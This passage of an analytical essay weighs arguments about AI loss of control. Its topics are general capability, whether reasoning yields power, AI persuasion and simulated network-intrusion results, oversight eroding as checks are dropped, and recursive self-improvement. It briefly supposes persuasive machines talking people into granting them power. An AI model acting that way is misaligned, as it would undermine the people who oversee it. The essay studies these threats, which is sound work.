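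Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research institute, published a similar analysis in 2025, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. (A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems.) The largest component was again general capability. The second largest distinguished models that do well at long tasks with software tools but less well at vision and maths. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models fitted the pattern so well. These results are weak evidence for Togelius's directions and stronger evidence for a common factor.

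A general factor in test scores does not prove that there is a general ability behind it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor appears whenever each test draws on a random handful of many small, unrelated skills, because any two tests will share some of them. Scores from AI models are harder still to interpret, because developers usually improve the data, size and training of a new model all at once, so it beats an old one at nearly everything. Similarly, running would correlate with spelling in a group that ranged from toddlers to adults, because both improve with age. Correlations among models of the same age and size would be a better guide to whether AI has a general ability, and they are probably weaker.

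Epoch's Capabilities Index assumes a single underlying ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. With a slope of 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty should get 88%, and one 10 points below it should get 12%. The method estimates every C, D and α together from the published scores, which lets Epoch compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

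The index gives each model a single capability score, C, so it cannot show that capability consists of several abilities. A model that is excellent at maths and poor at vision gets a score in between, and the formula then predicts both results wrongly. How well the predictions fit is evidence about whether one number is enough, but the index itself is not. The index also has no natural zero. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a model that scores 150 is not 50% more capable than one that scores 100.

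Models in the same family can do very well on one reasoning task and badly on another. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. That September a test called ClockBench asked eleven models to read clocks with hands. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right about 13% of the time, compared with about 89% for people. Newer models have probably improved, but we would expect a human medallist to be able to read a clock already. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that language models score above the human average on IQ tests. They point out that this doesn't make the models generally intelligent, because the tests may track wider ability only in people.

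The results fit one broad ability with large gaps better than a single smooth quantity or a collection of unrelated skills. Unrelated skills would not produce such a strong common factor, though some of its strength comes from comparing old models with new ones. The clock results would be hard to explain if a single number fully described a model's ability.

If general reasoning were a single quantity, it would make sense to ask when machines will surpass people, and a regulator could set one threshold. If it were a set of unrelated skills, there would be no such moment, and the argument would have to name the particular skills that threaten human control, such as persuasion or breaking into computers. If it is one broad ability with large gaps, a machine may be well ahead of people at most of what matters and still fail at something a child can do. As with Schneider's savants, such failures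 protect people only if nothing makes up for them. For example, an agent that cannot read a clock can still keep its appointments if somebody gives it the time as text.

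## Whether better reasoning gives more power over the world

A machine that reasons better than people threatens their control only if reasoning gives power to change the world. The main evidence that reasoning does this is people's power over other animals, which is also the basis of the chimpanzee analogy. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the same worry the "gorilla problem", because people now decide how much forest gorillas keep, even though gorillas are much stronger.

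In his 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky responds to readers who associate intelligence with chess and exams and think that guns or money matter more. He argues that guns and money both depend on intelligence, since people had to invent guns and mice don't use money.

Carlsmith gives a reason to expect that machines could reason better than people. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock can tick about two billion times a second. A fast clock doesn't make a machine a good reasoner, but the comparison suggests that reasoning in general isn't bound by the brain's limits.

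Carlsmith also notes that a single person with no education or equipment would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. That person has the same kind of brain as the people who decide what happens to the gorillas' forest, so the brain can't be the whole explanation for human power over gorillas.

### What people learn from one another

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but didn't prepare it safely. Both men died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

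The anthropologist Joseph Henrich tells this story in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) to show how little intelligence achieves without inherited knowledge. He builds on the work of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who argue that people can live almost anywhere because they copy one another. Small improvements add up over generations until the result is better than anything one person could have invented, and the people who use it often can't say why it works. Magnus Vinding applies a similar idea to AI in *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016). He attributes the human ability to achieve goals to the whole network of people and tools, of which any single brain is a small part.

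*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. The intelligence of all the people who lived between Alice and Bob probably produced much of what he enjoys.

A 2007 experiment in *Science* by Esther Herrmann and colleagues is relevant to this disagreement. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and cause and effect, such as following a hidden reward or choosing the right tool. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating and working out what someone intended. On the physical tasks, the children and chimpanzees were right about 68% of the time and the orangutans about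 59%. On the social tasks, the children were right about 74% of the time, while the chimpanzees and orangutans scored between 33% and 36%.

If people owed their power over the world to better general reasoning, the children should have been ahead on both sets of tasks. They were ahead only on the tasks that tested skills a child uses to learn from others, which favours the cultural account. But adults solve physical problems that no chimpanzee can, and the study doesn't show how much of that later ability comes from teaching. The primatologist Frans de Waal and others also objected that humans tested all the participants, which may have helped the children on the social tasks.

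Reasoning still matters on the cultural account, because learning from other people is itself a cognitive ability. But a machine as clever as one person would gain very little from cleverness alone, as Alice did, and would need access to what society knows. Language models already get much of this knowledge from text, and Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing information and at coordinating. Carlsmith notes that artificial agents could also form groups and build technology of their own. Some knowledge isn't written down, however. A factory's owner benefits from its designers' ideas even if neither the owner nor the internet has a record of those ideas.

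### Capability and power

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the word "intelligence" confuses the discussion. They replace it with *capability*, which is what a system can do, and *power*, which is "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate, so the difference must come from knowledge and technology. By the standards of people without technology, modern humans are already superintelligent.

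Comparing earlier and later humans can explain how human power grew, but it can't measure what the brain contributes, because both groups have the same brain. Similarly, if new shoes take ten seconds off a runner's time, that doesn't show that legs don't matter. Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to invent the steam engine and haven't done so, which suggests that the difference in brains matters.

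A better part of the argument is that AI extends human power if other technology does, so an AI system should be compared with a person who also has AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. Grace makes the same point about pictures. An AI agent that made art in late 2022 would have been much faster than a person in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person in late 2022 with an image generator.

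Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep growing without limit. They describe the usual fear as a chain in which more capability leads to more power, which leads to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they try to give it harmless aims. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about breaking the chain earlier, by limiting what AI systems have the means to do.

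They also think that, past some point, more capability will often stop helping. In chess, a person paired with a program can hardly do better than follow its advice, but they believe few important tasks are like chess. Many have what they call *irreducible error*, which comes from chance in the events themselves, so no amount of intelligence can remove it. If trained people already make little error beyond this, a more intelligent machine can't do much better. They forecast that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at two such tasks, predicting political events and persuading people to act against their own interest.

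### What intelligence earns

Grace doubts that being much cleverer gives someone much more power, even with full access to a modern society. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn about $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

One answer is that people differ too little in ability for such figures to mean much, and that a machine might be as far above a professor as the professor is above a dog. Grace replies that human differences can be large. The best and worst chess players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results, while an amateur may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random. But chess ratings also reflect years of practice at one game, so they are better evidence of how much people differ in a trained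 skill than of how much they differ in general reasoning.

The salary figures are also limited because they compare people who share the same laws and technology and who mostly sell their work to employers. On Grace's own account, the difference is small in that situation because someone twice as clever gets a larger share of what everyone can buy, but not technology that is twice as good. A machine that built technology and didn't share it would be in a different position, as European armies with rifles were when they fought people without them.

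The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years. Grace observes that it did not finish quickly once the mathematician John von Neumann joined. A machine somewhat cleverer than a person should not be expected to outdo what 100,000 people made together. She allows that a large set of AI systems might, so the number of machines matters as well as how clever each one is. The number matters more for software than for people because a company can run as many copies of a program as it has computers for. The important quantity is therefore the total amount of thinking that AI does towards its own ends, which Grace says the usual argument leaves out.

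She lists other things that help anyone gain power, such as money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty, and AI systems may lack most of them. If a program writes a successful advertisement, the fee goes to its owner, and the program can't vote or hold a bank account. People may also refuse to rely on a system whose aims they can't check. The one weakness she sees in this argument is that persuasive machines might talk people into giving them the power that the law withholds.

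### When the assistant no longer needs the person

The comparison between AI and people using AI assumes that the person still contributes something. In chess, this can stop being true once the program plays much better than its human partner, because any change the partner makes to its moves is more likely to harm the position than to improve it. The pair is then no stronger than the program alone, and if a tournament allowed programs to play without partners, they would soon be playing that way.

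Grace names some advantages that an agent could have over a person with an equally capable tool. An agent can take account of the final goal at each step of its work, while a tool doing one part of the job has no information about that goal. An agent also loses no time switching between thinking and using a separate device. She thinks this second advantage matters mostly for quick, unimportant tasks. For example, someone who multiplies fast in her head may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone choosing a mortgage has time to use a calculator.

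Even so, many small tasks can add up to a large part of a business. Suppose that a firm's AI system approves 1,000 invoices a day. A person needs three minutes to check each one, so checking them all takes 50 hours and costs £1,000 at £20 an hour. If the system gets one invoice in a thousand wrong and the average mistake costs £300, the firm spends £1,000 a day to save £300. It would do better to check only the 20 largest invoices, which takes one person an hour. The system is then in charge of the other 980 because the firm has stopped paying for those checks, without anyone having to decide that it should be.

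Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this. They write that when a person must approve every decision, the person usually becomes a rubber stamp, or the firm loses to a less careful competitor. They answer that control takes other forms, including audits, alarms and limits on what a system can reach, and that badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. The example of the 20 large invoices supports their argument, since the firm still has a reason to watch the decisions that could ruin it. But the market corrects only errors that show up in the accounts. A system that made the firm dependent on one supplier without anyone noticing might look profitable for years.

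The reply therefore weakens the claim that people using AI will always match AI, but it doesn't show that the AI will have goals of its own. If the AI keeps doing what its owner wants, the owner gains power from it even though no person handles the details.

### The forecasting prediction

The idea of irreducible error is easiest to see in a forecast. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

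p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p). If a candidate really has a 70% chance of winning, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21. Someone who says 60% expects 0.22, so the perfect forecaster does only slightly better.

The limit can change, however, because p depends on what anyone could know at the time. A forecaster who learns something that raises the candidate's chance to 95% has a new lower limit of about 0.05. Some of what looks like chance could be predicted from documents that nobody had time to read. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, mentions that Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in PDF files from Ethiopia's election board.

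When Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction in 2025, AI was clearly behind *superforecasters*, people who have predicted events unusually well over many questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), as of October 2025 the language model GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on a leaderboard where superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). The gap has since nearly closed.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on a public forecasting site, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning program, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The questions covered topics such as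 the price of oil, a hantavirus outbreak and restrictions on data centres.

This result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the best in the world, and the contest covers only about four months. The scoring also rewards forecasts for being closest to the truth for longest, which helps a program that can revise its answers at any hour. Narayanan and Kapoor had said their prediction might need some allowance for human limits of that kind. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes such tournament successes as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests.

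A stricter contest puts the ten best AI forecasters against a team of ten professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average difference per question for each season, where a negative number means that the people did better:

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
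| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that either side was better (p = 0.935, where values below 0.05 usually count as significant). When Wilson ranked every person and program separately, people still took the first four places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. ForecastBench asks AI systems hundreds of questions about future events and compares their accuracy with that of superforecasters. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, a result *AIA Forecaster* had already claimed for its own system in November 2025. But the institute last collected superforecasters'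 predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped competing two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute gives the same caveat and planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

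The prediction has held so far, because the AI programs have matched the professionals but not meaningfully outperformed them. The reason behind it has less support. If people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, the AI scores should level off at about the professionals' score. Two seasons of roughly matching the professionals fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the programs were about to overtake them. The record of human forecasters suggests that the limit was further away than most people's performance implied. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

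Power also depends on predicting what would happen after each possible choice, which is harder than predicting what will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. It also reports that experts thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

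But in a competitive market, even a small advantage can be valuable. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on events. It was the sixth-best return in the site's history, so luck probably helped. The money also went to a person, as one would expect from Grace's account.

### The persuasion prediction

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system, without being told which. They then rated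 the position again, and the researchers compared the change with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Persuaders | Number | Average shift towards the position, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people from an online panel | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
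| Debaters who came back for coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 6 models | About 12.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues coached them by letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' improvement after coaching was too small to rule out chance.

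The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Groups that made more claims persuaded more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

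Narayanan and Kapoor argued that speed matters in only a few tasks, but here it mattered in an ordinary conversation. They could fairly answer that the study gave the debaters no AI tools and disabled copying and pasting, so nobody could send a reply prepared in advance. A canvasser who sent AI-written messages might have matched the AI. That would fit their comparison, but the canvasser would be adding little.

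In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The persuaders were an AI system and 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The prediction is about people acting against their own interest, and none of this shows them doing so. Participants give up nothing by changing their opinion about government policy. They do give up something by donating 21 pence, but when Narayanan and Kapoor discussed an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, they pointed out that people often give to charity willingly. They raised this objection before these results, so they didn't invent it to explain them away.

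For ordinary persuasion, the results do undermine the reason they gave. A machine moved opinions about 50% more than elite debaters did, so skilled people can't already have been close to the limit of what conversation can do. There may still be a limit on talking people into harming themselves, because they have a reason to resist. But a victim of fraud usually thinks the deal is a good one, and the participants in this study were poor at noticing false claims.

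A direct test would have to try to harm people, which an ethics committee would rightly refuse. A mild version might give each participant £50 to put in one of two accounts and reward the persuader when the participant chooses the worse one. Human and AI persuaders could both lie about the accounts, and the researchers could repay the losses afterwards.

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, to see whether the effects had lasted. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A single conversation therefore gives an AI little lasting influence. But many people talk to the same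 chatbot every week, and the study did not test repeated conversations. The participants were also paid to take part and talked to strangers, so an AI might have less success against advice from a friend.

### From reasoning to reach

Attacks on computers show more directly how reasoning can extend what a system controls. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported testing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps in sequence. The model completed all of them in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never completed all 32.

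In Sotos's terms, the model began with few peripheral systems and gained more by reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's power depends only on what people give it. But the simulated network had no staff trying to stop the attack, and the institute had told the model to carry it out. Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect defenders to use AI to find the same weaknesses first. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly organisations fix the weaknesses they find, and a hospital that can't switch off its computers for an afternoon may be slow to fix them.

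Better reasoning has less effect when the work depends on slow physical processes. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with three years of design and analysis and seven years of trials with patients. A machine that did the design and analysis a thousand times faster would cut the total to just over seven years. A trial that has to show patients are still well after five years lasts at least five years, however clever its designer is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or institutions, from medicine to economic policy, because societies will not allow anyone to speed up those experiments freely.

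Better reasoning could still reduce the number of experiments needed. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail, so a company may run ten sets of trials for each drug it sells. If a machine could choose candidates well enough for one in three to succeed, the company would need only three sets of trials per drug, though each would take as long as before. The gain would depend on how many failures anyone could have predicted from existing knowledge, which is still unknown for many diseases.

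## Whether an ability can be used to increase itself

Many people who worry about AI think that reasoning, unlike strength or speed, can be used to produce more of itself. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

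The first part of this is hard to dispute, since a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity must beat them at designing machines. But that doesn't guarantee an explosion. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and the machines would then improve ever more slowly.

The contrast with physical ability seems obvious for a car, since its speed does little to help anyone design the next one. The contrast holds less well for other machines.

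### Machines that helped to make better machines

A screw-cutting lathe moves a cutting tool along a turning metal bar, and a screw in the lathe controls the tool's speed. Around 1800 the London engineer Henry Maudslay used lathes of this kind to make more accurate screws, which could then guide more accurate lathes. A lathe copies the errors in its own screw into every screw it cuts, so someone had to measure and correct those errors before the next lathe could be more accurate.

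Steam engines had a similar loop. Thomas Newcomen's 1712 engine burned coal and pumped water out of a coal mine, so engines helped miners reach the fuel for more engines. James Watt's later engine used much less coal, but it needed a cylinder bored more accurately than earlier tools allowed. The ironmaster John Wilkinson had a new machine that could bore the cylinder, and he used one of Watt's first engines to blow air into a furnace at his works.

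In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that the latest tools have always helped to build the next ones. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who gives Intel as an example. Intel's engineers used computers containing its faster chips to design the next chips, so the company's product improved its ability to make that product. But Naam observed in 2010 that Intel was growing more slowly, in percentage terms, as it got larger. No explosion had followed, even though some of the calculations in chip design were already far beyond what any person could do.

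In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Scott Alexander uses strength as an example of an ability that can increase itself. He imagines steroids in a box with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can take the steroids and become stronger. He thinks people have already had small intelligence explosions of this kind, for example when they invented writing and could pass on what they knew. He says the steroid example shows only that the idea of an explosion makes sense, not that one will happen.

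A strong man who opens a box containing a dose that makes him stronger gets only one increase. For his strength to explode, he would need a row of boxes, each with a tighter lid than the last, and each dose would have to make him strong enough to open the next box. If the lids tightened faster than the doses strengthened him, he would soon be stuck. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has no premise about how quickly further increases in intelligence become harder to achieve.

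Physical abilities can therefore also be used to increase themselves, but in the physical cases people supplied the designs. More steam pressure would never have given Watt the idea of saving coal by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, and somebody else had to make the steroids in Alexander's example and put them in the box. A machine that could design the improvements itself would take over the step that had always depended on people.

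In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of components on a chip every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip makers had to keep hiring even as their design software improved. If machines could do the researchers' work, a chip maker could do more research without finding and training more people.

Vinding doubts that this would change as much as it seems to. Even with a million times as many agents writing software, he says, AI developers would soon run short of other things, such as hardware and energy, and further progress would then depend on whether the whole economy could grow explosively. He is right that removing one obstacle exposes the next, but his examples don't show how much progress would happen before those shortages.

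### When each improvement comes sooner than the last

In a simple model, a machine's capability equals the total research effort so far, raised to some power r. The machines do the research, so the effort they put in each month is proportional to their capability. Doubling capability requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but machines that are twice as capable also supply effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

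If r is 1.2, that comes to about 0.89, and each doubling is quicker than the one before. If r is 0.7, it comes to about 1.35, and each doubling is slower. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 3.3 years | 14.5 years | 53 years |

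The machines in the bottom row improve themselves, as those in the top row do. They eventually become about a thousand times more capable, but society has half a century to adjust. With an r of 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a little over nine years. That is impossible, so the formula must fail at some point, probably because the machines run out of some physical resource.

The formula applies to any capability that feeds back into its own improvement, whether that is thinking, the accuracy of a lathe or the amount of coal an engine brings up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly places the threshold for AI at the point where a small gain in research ability raises later research productivity by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of progress. This point doesn't correspond to a fixed level of intelligence, because it also depends on the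 field. A mediocre machine might reach it where many easy discoveries remain, even if a brilliant one would not in a field that people had nearly exhausted.

Reasoning software may still have more room to improve than most physical machines. Vinding notes that engines and power stations typically reach 15 to 40% of the greatest efficiency that physics allows, so nobody can double their efficiency more than once or twice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, on a basic measure of text prediction. That is equivalent to doubling the efficiency of training more than nine times. This must have a limit too, but nobody knows where it is.

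The model also treats capability as one number, with the problems that any such number has, and it assumes that doubling a machine's capability is equivalent to adding a second machine. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to the second assumption because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does per unit of computing on those tasks. A company could run a million copies of a weak model and still make no progress on a problem that was too hard for any one of them.

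### Estimates of r

The best records come from chess software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the history of Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change. The researchers converted every gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, and measured effort by the number of tests. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value is probably below 1 but could be above it.

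The central estimates are above 1 for four other kinds of software, including programs that recognise images and programs that learn from rewards. Epoch AI gives these estimates less weight because each rests on a single average growth rate. The estimates for the American economy as a whole are only 0.25 to 0.32. At 0.32, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the one before.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* draws a bolder conclusion from this sort of evidence. It finds that AI software probably improves faster than the number of researchers grows, which would put r above 1. If so, the first systems able to do all AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months, on existing computers.

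Research also depends on computing power. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022 and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models needed about a third as much computing each year for the same result. Probably about two thirds of the research money went on computing. If computing and staff are weighted by their shares of spending, research effort grew a little over threefold a year, and r is just below 1.

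That figure describes a period in which staff and computers both increased. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers would rise sharply while the number of chips stayed the same. If people account for only a third of research input, Ho and Whitfill calculate that the relevant r is only a third as large, which brings all their estimates below 1. The outlook for a software explosion is worse if experiments are strictly necessary, because progress would then grow only as fast as the computing available for experiments, however many researchers there were.

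Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. A test that needed 1,000 chips last year may need 300 this year, so the same stock of chips allows more tests. This helps only if small tests are a good guide to large models. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that much recent progress in algorithms improves results mainly at large scale. In their extreme example, capability equals the amount of training computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithm, but quality above the amount of computing adds nothing. With 100 units of computing, raising the quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further, even to 1,000, has no effect without more computing.

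As in drug development, AI may speed up one part of the work and leave another untouched. Suppose that training a model takes 50 hours of preparing practice problems and 50 hours of learning from them. If AI makes the preparation ten times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 55. Another tenfold speedup in preparation saves only 4.5 more hours. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of progress like this a "growth spurt", because it accelerates for a while and then stalls when the part that AI has not sped up takes most of the time.

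Some of these limits could loosen. If better AI earns more money, companies can buy more chips, and growth in computing power could keep progress accelerating even when r for software alone is below 1. But that loop depends on factories and power stations, so it would probably be slower than one that runs entirely in software.

Ho and Whitfill think the existing estimates of r are too weak to settle the question. Their count of research effort leaves out universities, whose inputs probably grew more slowly, and including them would raise r. They want companies to run experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers.

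### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure would be inflated if they overrate work done by Claude models. The company also said it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

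These two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% as long, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. Some of the work Claude leads may also be work that nobody would have bothered to do without it, which would add to Claude's share without bringing the next model sooner.

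Other figures suggest the same thing and are equally hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because a program can write a thousand lines where ten would be enough. OpenAI's figure measures how much of its research computing goes to AI coding, which shows that the company expects a return.

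Research also requires choosing what to try. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about research with those of its human researchers. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This result is more relevant to Good's argument than a count of lines of code because it concerns the part of design that people had kept for themselves, though it comes from a company testing its own product.

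Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether all this is enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress would speed up even if companies added no more people or chips. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their reasoning goes as follows:

1. AI algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also roughly tripled. Growth in effort therefore produces about equal growth in efficiency, which corresponds to an r of about 1.
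2. Raising a model by one point on the index takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient.
3. To keep up the same pace of progress after that, research effort must also rise by about 15%.
4. So if a model that is one point better makes research at least 15% more productive, the improvement pays for the next one.

They then estimate the actual productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

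Anyone can redo their calculation with different assumptions, and reasonable changes alter the result a lot. The fourfold figure is probably too high. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In an experiment that Joel Becker and colleagues ran at the research organisation METR in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% a point. Making engineers faster also doesn't make experiments run faster. If labour counts for a third of research, even a fourfold gain in labour would multiply research output by about 1.6, or 3% a point. That would also explain why Anthropic has seen no sustained doubling.

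However, the 9% is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the return on those points would be about 19% each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the return has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Companies could narrow the range of estimates considerably by publishing how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI labour.

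AI progress might also accelerate in only some abilities. AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, and AI research includes a lot of such work. A company's software could therefore keep getting better at training models while those models improve slowly at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that better performance on general tasks may not help with whichever research task is holding up progress, and that more research does not always yield better systems.

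Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Good would have expected an intelligence explosion to follow. But if r were below 1, each successor would take longer to build than the last unless people kept adding chips.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to play a gradually larger role in AI development, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The evidence so far fits this view. Programs have helped write and test other programs for decades, and Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose quickly, but it started from a low base and people still supervised the work.

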